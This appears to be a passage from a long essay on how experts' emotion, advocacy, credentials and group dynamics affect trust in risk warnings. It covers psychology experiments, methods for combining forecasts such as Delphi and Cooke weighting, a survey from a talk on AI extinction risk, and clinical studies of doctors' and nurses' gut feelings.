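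Anger might reduce trust in experts more than fear does. *Emotional researchers or emotional audiences?* (2023) reports a survey experiment in which 2,046 people trusted information from climate researchers less if a description called the researchers angry than if it called them sad or mentioned no emotion. The effect was very small, and it did not appear in a second experiment with 1,219 people. The participants' own feelings were much more closely related to their trust. Those who were angry or sad about the climate took the researchers more seriously, whatever emotion the researchers were said to feel. This was a correlation, so it may mean only that people who already accept climate science are both more upset and more trusting.

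People seem to judge strangers who are not scientists more harshly. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) reports six experiments on how Americans judge other people's feelings about climate change in news stories, text messages and social media. In the first, 865 people read a short article that quoted a schoolteacher on having children in an uncertain world. Participants rated the teacher's response as less appropriate if the teacher described being overwhelmed by sadness or fear, but on average still more appropriate than not. The teacher's gender made no difference.

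The emotional teachers also said they struggled to get through the day, so participants may have been reacting to how extreme the feelings were. But a later experiment, with a mother who opposed or supported lessons about climate change, produced a similar result even among people who agreed with her. Across the six experiments, Andrews and colleagues found that people generally considered emotional statements less authentic than neutral ones. That scepticism is reasonable, because a stranger can usually claim a feeling falsely without consequence.

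These results do not support the belief that scientists must sound detached to be believed. If scientists overestimate the penalty for showing concern, they will hide worries they could safely have expressed, and the public will hear less alarm than the experts feel. However, van Eck and van der Meer note that scientists may be more afraid of their colleagues than of the public. An experiment on the public can't measure that fear, which could keep experts quiet even if the public would have trusted them.

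### Scientists who recommend policies

Scientists who say what governments should do are taking a different risk, because they are adding a value judgment to their findings. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed more than 1,200 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post promoted an interview in which he did one of six things:

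- reported a recent finding
- described the risks and effects of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of several policies
- called for action without saying what kind
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations
- called for more nuclear power stations

Only the call for nuclear power reduced his credibility. The other five statements did not noticeably change what people thought of him or of climate scientists in general. According to the publisher's summary, people may object when a scientist takes a specific position, but a call for limits on coal is just as specific. It seems more likely that people objected to nuclear power itself. If so, they lowered their opinion of the scientist's expertise because they disliked his recommendation, which is a poor reason unless they had independent grounds for thinking it mistaken.

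In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, one of the researchers describes limits of the experiment. Participants saw the post but not the interview, so they never heard Wilson argue for a policy at length. None of his statements was openly partisan, and participants rated all of them as more scientific than political. He was an older white man, and the public might be less tolerant of advocacy by scientists who do not fit the stereotype of a scientist. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, even when he only reported a finding.

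Partisan statements do appear to reduce trust. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of the endorsement became less likely to regard American scientists as well informed or unbiased, and their trust in *Nature* itself fell considerably more. Biden's supporters did not trust scientists significantly more after learning of it. The study also shows that one institution's statement can affect how people regard experts who had no part in it.

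Some scientists go further and join protests. *Out of the labs and into the streets* reports an experiment in which Americans read news stories about climate protests, with or without a scientist's involvement. The scientist's involvement made no difference to any outcome. This null result is harder to interpret than the one about Professor Wilson's pessimism. Only 29% of the participants who read about a scientist's involvement mentioned it when they described the story, so some may not have noticed it. Every version also included a paragraph on what scientists say about warming, so participants who did notice the scientist may have felt that they had already heard the scientific view.

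A minister has a further reason to separate an expert's advice from their predictions. In the experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, someone who disliked nuclear power could have rejected Wilson's policy and still believed everything he said about the climate. The drop in his credibility suggests that some participants let their dislike of the policy affect whether they believed him. An expert who wants to be believed about a danger might do better to publish the estimate first and argue for a remedy separately, particularly if the remedy is unpopular.

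### Credentials against arguments

The experiments on emotion and advocacy varied how a scientist spoke. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied whether the arguments were strong or weak and how much expertise their source had. They gave undergraduates a message that went against the students' existing attitudes, on an issue that would affect some of them personally but not others.

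Petty and colleagues thought that people can be persuaded either by thinking carefully about the arguments or by relying on "peripheral cues", such as who is speaking. Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, a textbook chart of data from their experiment with students, shows that the quality of the arguments mattered more than the source when the issue affected the students personally, and that the source mattered more when it did not.

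Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern with likeable and unlikeable speakers. People involved in the issue changed their opinions more when they read six arguments than when they read fewer, and liking the speaker made no difference. For uninvolved people, the likeable speaker was more persuasive and the number of arguments made no difference. In a second experiment, one argument from a likeable speaker persuaded uninvolved people more than five from an unlikeable one. For involved people, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive.

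Involved people reason better than uninvolved people when the uninvolved rely on a speaker's likeability, which is usually poor evidence that the speaker is right. But someone with little at stake may sensibly save effort by trusting an expert. Someone with a lot at stake can ignore the expert's credentials only if they understand the argument well enough that the credentials add no further evidence. A personal stake makes people try harder, but it doesn't give them the technical knowledge to judge the argument. A minister whose career depends on a dam may read the technical report with great care, pay less attention to who wrote it, and be worse off as a result.

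Chaiken's involved readers might also have taken a shortcut by counting the arguments rather than evaluating them. Six arguments are better than two only if they are sound and do not all depend on the same evidence. A reader who only counted them would look attentive in this experiment but would still be easy to mislead.

Probability theory offers a standard for how much the source and the evidence should matter together. Suppose an adviser reports a finding that the listener cannot inspect. A reliable adviser reports it only if it exists, while an unreliable one reports it half the time regardless. Let r be the probability that the adviser is reliable, a the probability that the finding exists if the danger is real, and b the probability that it exists if the danger is not real. The likelihood ratio of the report is then:

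(ra + (1 − r)/2) / (rb + (1 − r)/2)

Say that strong evidence exists for 80% of real dangers and 10% of false ones, and weak evidence for 40% and 20%. If the danger was 50% likely beforehand, the listener should now put it at:

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser 30% likely to be reliable | 61% | 53% |
| Adviser 90% likely to be reliable | 85% | 64% |
| Listener can inspect the evidence | 89% | 67% |

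Replacing the doubtful adviser with the trustworthy one adds 24 percentage points if the reported evidence is strong, but only 11 if it is weak. Good credentials therefore help a listener most when the report would be alarming if true. In the bottom row, the listener has seen the evidence, so the adviser's reliability no longer matters.

By this standard, both groups of students in Petty and colleagues' experiment should have used both the source and the arguments, unless they could fully assess the arguments for themselves. The chart shows the relative size of the two effects, so the students may have done this to some extent. It doesn't show whether they gave each the right weight, because the experiment did not establish how reliable they thought the source was or how well they could judge the arguments.

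Studies of fear appeals offer a rough check on whether people combine fear with their judgment of the source or the arguments. Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include four pairs of samples that compare a frightening message from a more credible source with one from a less credible source. The message had a larger effect with the more credible source in three of the pairs. Two of those three come from a 1975 Japanese study by Fukada, in which the effect rose from −0.19 to 0.58 and from 0.31 to 0.89. The data also include eight pairs that compare strong and weak arguments, and the effect was larger with strong arguments in seven.

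Most of these samples are small, with as few as 23 people, and some of the differences are tiny. Still, the results count against the idea that a frightened audience stops caring about who is speaking and why. If the pattern is real, experts can express alarm without weakening a good argument, but they cannot rely on it to make a bad argument persuasive. However, as the fictional drug shows, an audience that knows nothing about a subject may be unable to tell a good argument from an invented one.

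### A talk on AI risk at Harvard

In March 2026, Harvard held a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much more capable than humans would lead to human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

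Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report surveys of the audience from before and after the event. The main question asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys, and their median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

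That figure makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer after the event, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

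The people who knew least about the subject moved the most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts were self-described, and their fall came from just two people changing their answers. Kestin and Soares rightly treat it as weak evidence. The difference between the other groups is clearer, but it has at least two explanations. A perfectly rational audience would show this pattern, because people who have already heard an argument should not change their minds when they hear it again. The pattern would also appear if newcomers could not see what was wrong with the argument. Smart and Fejer's participants also moved furthest on the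 subject they knew nothing about, and in that case there was no danger.

This was an unusual audience. Before Soares spoke, the median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some of that gap may come from AI's progress between the surveys and from the wording, because the researchers were not asked to assume that development would be unimpeded. But people who go to an evening talk about a book with that title are likely to be more interested in the danger than most, and perhaps more worried. The near-unanimous support for making the danger a global priority also contrasts with 70% in a national poll in 2023 and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Half the audience did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have been the most engaged.

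There was no control group, so Kestin and Soares cannot separate the effect of the argument from everything else that happened that evening. Listeners may have responded to the reasons, to Soares's evident conviction or to the reaction of the people around them. Some may have felt that a higher answer was expected after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Others might have changed their answer because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Kestin was the moderator, and Soares, who runs an institute that campaigns on this danger, was the speaker. They disclose their roles and discuss most of these limits.

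Two of their interpretations go further than the data allow. They report that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But skilful persuasion would make people more confident too, whether or not the argument was sound. They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall change. This compares the hypothesis that people who changed their answers were much more likely to move up than down with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to do either. It is strong evidence that people who changed their answers mostly raised them, but it is not evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

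Researchers could separate the effect of alarm from the effect of argument by randomly assigning people to hear an expert's reasons in a neutral voice, the expert's alarm without the reasons, both, or neither. Another randomly assigned group could hear an expert who disagrees. This experiment would measure only persuasion. To find out whether alarm helps people judge better, researchers would need to use past warnings, some right and some wrong, and an audience that did not know which were which.

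## Experiments on group influence and on methods of combining judgments

Experts usually form their views among colleagues, and the theory of cascades predicts that they will sometimes set aside their own evidence to follow the others. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether people do this. They used two urns, one containing two light balls and one dark ball, and the other two dark and one light. They threw a die to choose an urn, and the participants did not know the result. Six students then took turns to draw a ball, put it back and guess which urn it came from. The others heard each guess but did not see the ball. A correct guess earned $2.

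Each student draws a ball whose colour indicates the right urn two times in three. If the first two students guess the same urn, a third who draws the other colour should still agree with them, because the odds are 2 to 1 that the first two are right. In the main version of the experiment, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Some settled on the wrong urn. If everyone reasoned perfectly, about one cascade in five would be wrong, because the first two balls are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both correct with probability 4/9.

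Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, questioned whether people join cascades for the reason the theory gives. Most guesses cannot be used to test this, because a student whose ball agrees with the earlier guesses will make the same guess whether copying or not. In their experiment, the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than Bayesian reasoning. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments. On average, people went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were greater than about 2 to 1, although they would have earned more by doing so whenever the odds were better than even.

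This stubbornness loses the individual money but preserves information for everyone else. Suppose the first two dam inspectors have announced alarm, and a third whose own reading is calm joins them only half the time. A third alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3, compared with 1 in a pure cascade and 2.3 if the inspectors were independent. If the third inspector instead announces calm, he cannot be copying the others, so his announcement counts as much as an independent reading. A minister can therefore learn more from an expert who disagrees after hearing all the others than from one who agrees.

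### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers, whereas urn experiments force people to choose between two answers. Participants could revise their estimates after seeing either the average of the others' answers or all of them. The estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and participants grew more confident. According to Gürçay's *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), the groups with feedback did no better than the combined estimates of people who had worked alone.

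Suppose four engineers estimate next winter's worst flood at 2, 3, 5 and 6 metres, and it turns out to be 6. If they see that their average is 4 and each moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 3, 3.5, 4.5 and 5. The average is still 4, but the range no longer includes the actual level. A minister who sees only the final estimates will overestimate how much the engineers know.

Becker and colleagues (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that exchanging estimates can improve accuracy. In their decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw the average of those neighbours' estimates. In their centralised networks, one person was connected to everyone else and had far more influence. *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, summarising the study, says that both individual accuracy and the group average improved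 significantly in the decentralised networks. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* notes that the centralised groups were more likely to become less accurate.

Becker and colleagues attributed the improvement to the fact that accurate people tend to revise their estimates less. If the engineer who said 6 metres stays there while the other three move halfway towards the average, the new average is 4.25, which is closer to the truth. A person at the centre of the group can have a larger effect in either direction. If the other three move halfway towards the engineer who said 2, the average falls to 3, and if they move halfway towards the one who said 6, it rises to 5.

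Network structure alone can't explain why the two experiments disagree, because nobody was at the centre of Lorenz and colleagues' groups either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, looked for an explanation in the estimates people started with. They reanalysed four published experiments with 2,885 participants, 99 groups and 54 tasks. For each task, they checked whether a bell curve or a lopsided curve with a long upper tail fitted the first estimates better. The long-tailed curve fitted better for most tasks, and on these tasks social contact was more likely to improve the group's average. Centralised groups also had smaller errors than decentralised groups on these tasks, but larger errors on tasks where the bell curve fitted better.

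An example shows how giving one person extra influence could help. Five engineers estimate the losses from a flood at $10, $12, $15, $20 and $300 million, and the true figure is $18 million. The average is $71.4 million because one engineer is wildly wrong. If one of the five is chosen at random and that person's estimate is given an extra weight of one third, with the ordinary average making up the other two thirds, the result is closer to the true figure four times in five, at between $51 million and $54 million, but it is $148 million the rest of the time.

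Averaged over all five possibilities, the error is the same as before. In their theoretical analysis, Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often the centralised estimate comes closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that other measures of error could change which structure looks best. Their reanalysis also had to assume that influence became more centralised once people had communicated. The minister could more simply use the median, which is $15 million here and needs no central figure. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, an experiment with more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions, used the median for its numerical questions.

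### The smoke-filled room

People also influence one another without exchanging estimates. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. If students in groups of three had behaved as they would have alone, at least one should have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did so in only three of eight (38%). Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. These differences are large, although the experiment included few groups.

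One standard explanation in *Bystander Apathy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes somebody else will act first. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their own uncertainty and mistake everyone else's calm appearance for confidence. The students themselves said they had decided there was no fire. They took the smoke for steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. Almost all denied paying much attention to the others.

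Other people's calm can be good evidence that there is no danger. Suppose someone thinks the smoke is as likely to be dangerous as harmless, and that people judging for themselves react to dangerous smoke 75% of the time and to harmless smoke 25% of the time. If two companions have each judged for themselves and stay seated, the probability of danger falls to 10%. If they are only watching to see what others do, it should hardly fall. The students may have assumed that their companions had made up their minds when they were still waiting. Even at 10%, reporting the smoke would have been sensible, because it takes a minute and a fire can kill.

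Later studies broadly support the finding that company makes people less likely to act. Barleben and O’Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. But the effect depends on the situation:

- The British Psychological Society reported an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues in which participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. If he was small, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with a companion. If he was large and more dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%.
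- Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer (1983), in *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention*, found that larger groups were less likely to help if their members had little connection to one another, but more likely to help if they were cohesive.
- Stalder (2008) found that when bystanders could not communicate freely, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. Each member may be less likely to act, but only one has to.

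These results suggest that experts' silence is least reassuring when a danger is ambiguous and the experts are strangers who can watch one another. However, the results come from emergencies that lasted minutes, while experts who disagree over a technology have years to talk.

### Yudkowsky and Grace on fire alarms

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the smoke experiment to AI that could match people across most intellectual work. He argued that smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, yet people will leave for the alarm and hesitate over the smoke. He thought this is because the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

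He predicted that no such alarm would sound for AI. Every sign short of the finished technology would be open to dispute, and people would go on mistaking their fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the evidence. He proposed a way to tell the two apart. Someone who thinks a 50% chance of advanced AI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on should imagine that everyone on Earth shares that estimate and thinks it proper to act. If acting now feels very different in that imagined case, he argued, the hesitation was not about the probability.

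Yudkowsky also described a conference at which well-known AI researchers agreed that such AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were confident would not happen within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that they had been saying what their audience expected, without a real model of future progress. The silence suggests that their confidence was shallow, but people can have reasons for a broad forecast and still struggle to make a specific one on the spot.

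Grace (2021), of the research organisation AI Impacts, agreed that shame about looking afraid probably suppresses caution but rejected much of the rest. She first objected that fire alarms do not reliably get a group to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a woman surrounded by actors stayed in her seat even with an alarm ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a vest told them to. Grace thought that alarms work mainly by waking or alerting people who have seen no smoke, and partly by giving people an impersonal reason to leave or an authority to obey. Her evidence is informal but enough to show that common knowledge is not the whole explanation.

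Grace also argued that people rarely wait for one decisive event. Someone mentions a strange smell, another person agrees, a third goes to look, and the group gradually becomes more or less concerned. She gave the example of genetic engineering in the 1970s, when a few scientists worried about the safety of certain experiments. Their concern grew despite opposition from colleagues and led to the Asilomar conference. Once a worried group exists, its members may even win one another's approval by sounding worried, as happens when a danger becomes a political cause, so embarrassment would no longer hold all of them back.

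Her most important objection is that the experiment may not show a bias. Three people have more evidence between them than one, and a lone person may be too easily frightened. The smoke was harmless, so the groups that ignored it were right. Embarrassment also cannot explain everything. In an earlier experiment, students in separate rooms heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. They responded more slowly if they believed more people were listening, although none of those people could see them.

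Grace is right that an experiment with only false alarms can't show whether groups judge danger worse than individuals. But the groups in the smoke experiment did not pool their evidence usefully, since they mostly watched one another's faces. Public concern about AI has grown greatly since 2017 without any event that everyone accepted as proof, which fits Grace's gradual account. This growth does not refute Yudkowsky, because he allowed that concern might become acceptable shortly before the technology arrived.

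Their practical advice differs less than their theories. Yudkowsky wanted people to act without waiting for agreement, and Grace wanted them to correct for a bias towards nonchalance and look for ways to reduce it. She suggested that policies written well in advance can help, because the people who write them don't look frightened and the people who follow them have an excuse. For example, a minister could decide now which test result on a dam would trigger an evacuation, so that no engineer has to be the first to call for one.

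### Four ways to combine judgments

A minister can also limit herding by controlling what experts see of one another and choosing how to combine their answers. Four well-known methods need different things from the experts:

| Method | What experts supply | Uses their reasons? | Needs questions with known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Estimates and reasons, over several rounds | Yes | No |
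| Cooke's method | Ranges for uncertain quantities | No | Yes, to set each expert's weight |
| Extremised average | Probabilities | No | Yes, to choose how far to push |
| Surprisingly popular answer | An answer and a prediction of how others will answer | No | No |

The answers in the last column concern how each method runs. Testing whether any of them works always requires known answers.

### Delphi

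Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately and give their reasons. An organiser circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organiser usually takes the average or median. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague or change one's mind, and the reasons let experts respond to new evidence instead of just moving towards the majority. The two engineers in the earlier example could discover from the summary that they had six concrete samples in common.

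Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi was more accurate than a plain combination of separate judgments in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. Many of these experiments used students, and many circulated only numbers, so they did not fully test the exchange of reasons. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright (1996) found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

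Almaatouq and colleagues suggest treating Delphi as a relatively decentralised network and open discussion as a centralised one, because talkative or persuasive people can dominate a discussion. If so, Delphi's advantage should be smallest when the first estimates contain extreme errors that a discussion would correct. Delphi also can't add evidence that nobody on the panel has. Experts with the same training may exchange reasons for three rounds and still agree on a mistake. Their final agreement will then look more impressive than their first answers did.

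### Cooke's weighting by performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how uncertain they are. Each expert gives three figures for a quantity: a low one that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high one that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. They do this for the question of interest and for a set of "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. If an expert is well calibrated, then on 20 seed questions about one answer should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

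The calibration score comes from a statistical test of how surprising an expert's results would be if the expert were well calibrated. Suppose that, of 20 true values, 1 falls below an expert's 90% range, 8 fall between the bottom of the range and the expert's median estimate, 10 fall between the median and the top, and 1 falls above the range. That expert scores about 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. If another expert's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, half the values are outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them, and the score is about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The overconfident expert would need to score thousands of times higher than the first on this second measure to get the same weight. The method can also drop experts with low calibration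 scores.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when both were scored on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. That comparison favours performance weighting because the weights were fitted to the questions used to test them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies.

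Performance weighting won on Cooke's combined score. On the held-out questions, its ranges were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but less well calibrated. A minister who most fears being surprised might therefore prefer equal weights. Performance weighting also depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the real one. An engineer can get a high weight by knowing how concrete ages and still have poor judgment about a new kind of dam.

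### Pushing averages towards the extremes

The average of several probabilities is often too cautious. If two inspectors start from even odds and reach 70% by independent readings, their combined evidence supports 84%, as the cascade example showed, but the average of their answers is still 70%. Extremising corrects for this. If p is the average probability, the adjusted probability is:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

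This raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. If both inspectors had relied on the same reading, a would need to be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. The right value of a therefore depends on how much evidence the experts share, and organisers usually estimate it from past questions.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) showed in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* that making averaged forecasts more extreme brought them closer to what happened. Averages tend to be too close to 50% for two reasons. First, each forecaster stays nearer 50% to allow for evidence they lack, although others in the group may have it. Second, random errors in forecasts near 0 or 100% can go much further towards the middle of the scale than towards the end, so they pull the average towards 50%.

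For warnings about rare dangers, the formula can move the average in the wrong direction. Suppose a danger has a base rate of 2%, and two experts each have independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. Each expert arrives at 14%, and their combined evidence supports 57%. But because 14% is below 50%, the formula with a = 2 treats it as evidence against the danger and lowers it to under 3%, even though both experts had raised their estimates from the base rate. An organiser should instead push the average away from the probability the experts started with, which may be a guess if the danger is new.

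### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many people to say Philadelphia, so the share who reject Philadelphia is larger than the group predicts.

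The same reasoning can apply to a dam. Suppose 90% of engineers would call it safe if it were safe, and 65% would call it safe if it were dangerous, because only a few specialists would recognise the warning signs. A majority will say "safe" in either case. Engineers who know these figures but are unsure about the dam will predict that between 65% and 90% of engineers will say "safe". If only 65% do, "dangerous" is more popular than they predicted, and the method selects it.

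Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgments of whether skin lesions were malignant. Across 490 questions, it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The method is attractive for judging new dangers because it doesn't require a track record, but it requires people who can predict their colleagues' answers reasonably well.

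That requirement is a serious weakness when a minority holds views that others have barely noticed. Suppose 10% of engineers believe an unfounded theory that a dam is about to fail and correctly predict that 10% will say so, while everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, so the theory is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. The same can happen if engineers keep their fears to themselves, as the students did with the smoke, because colleagues will underestimate how many are worried. Alarm would then be surprisingly popular in a confidential survey whether or not the dam was dangerous.

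## Clinical studies that test unexplained worry against outcomes

Asking experts how worried they are is useful only if their worry tends to be right. In medicine, researchers can test this directly, even for worry that experts cannot explain. Doctors and nurses often feel that something is wrong with a patient before they can say what it is, and the outcome usually becomes clear within days. If they record the feeling before anyone knows the outcome, researchers can compare how often it arises in patients who become seriously ill and in those who do not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio for alarm without argument.

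### Gut feelings about sick children

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,890 children with an acute illness who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each consultation, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. Twenty-one of the children later spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

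The most useful results concern the 3,369 children who did not seem seriously ill on examination, because a gut feeling about one of them went against the doctor's own stated assessment:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

Doctors had a gut feeling about 33% of the children with a serious infection and 1.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 25.5. The feeling therefore raised the probability of a serious infection from 0.18% to 4.3%, and its absence lowered it to 0.12%.

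Even with such a high ratio, 22 of these gut feelings were wrong for every one that was right. By the formula for the warning threshold, a doctor should act on the feeling if missing an infection is more than 22 times as bad as an unnecessary check. It is easy to accept that missing meningitis is that much worse than taking an unnecessary second look. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that the doctor examine the child fully, seek advice from a more experienced clinician, and tell the parents what to watch for. They do not recommend sending every such child to hospital.

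The estimate rests on only six infections, so it is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82.0, which puts the probability after a gut feeling between 1.4% and 13%. If the doctor had felt nothing about one of the two sick children, the ratio would have been about half as large. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, so hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have been missed.

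Much of the feeling seems to have come from the parents. Doctors were far more likely to have it if a parent said the illness was unlike any the child had had before. In those cases the doctor was partly relaying what the parent knew from watching the child for years. Drowsiness, changed breathing and not laughing also contributed, but the factors the researchers recorded together explained only about a third of the variation in the feeling.

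Doctors did not always act on their own alarm. They failed to refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, although they had a gut feeling that something was wrong with four of those nine.

### Weaker results in England and Latvia

A larger English study found gut feeling much less useful. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed more than 8,000 children with a cough and respiratory infection who saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. Clinicians had a gut feeling about 20% of the children. Of those, 1.8% were hospitalised with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. The likelihood ratio calculated from the study's counts is only 1.9.

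Even that small effect nearly disappeared once Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for age, wheezing, laboured breathing and other recorded features. The odds of going into hospital were 2.5 times as high for children who prompted a gut feeling before the adjustment, and 1.1 times as high after it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89). The recorded features accounted for most of the association, so the gut feeling added little to the notes.

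The two studies may have measured different things. Turnbull and colleagues suspect that their clinicians reported a gut feeling whenever a child had a significant illness, whereas the Flemish doctors reported one for only 3% of children. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at gut feelings about children who did not seem very ill, they still found no clear link with hospital admission, but there were too few such children to rule one out. The English study also counted any hospital admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and viral wheeze, while the Flemish study counted only specific infections, mostly confirmed by tests. Doctors' intuition might be better at detecting pneumonia than at predicting hospital admission for croup.

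*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) reports on 162 children with fever at a children's emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. A clinician's gut feeling had a likelihood ratio of 3.1, which raised the probability of infection from 28% to 55%. But 21 of the 23 infected children who prompted the feeling also had at least one recognised danger sign, such as drowsiness or rapid breathing, so a checklist would have caught nearly all of them.

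The Riga doctors also recorded when they felt reassured. Only two of the 46 children they felt reassured about had a serious infection, so reassurance lowered the probability from 28% to 4%.

### Nurses' worry about patients in hospital

Nurses on hospital wards watch the same patients for hours and often notice a change before a doctor does. Many hospitals let them call an emergency team because they are worried, even when no other signs show that the patient is deteriorating (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025, *When Nurses Worry*).

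In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw and colleagues reviewed the early research and found 37 signs behind nurses' worry, which they sorted into ten groups. They also reported that nurses often worried before vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure changed. However, the studies were retrospective. Because the researchers started with patients who had collapsed, they did not learn how often nurses worried about patients who were fine, so they could not calculate a likelihood ratio.

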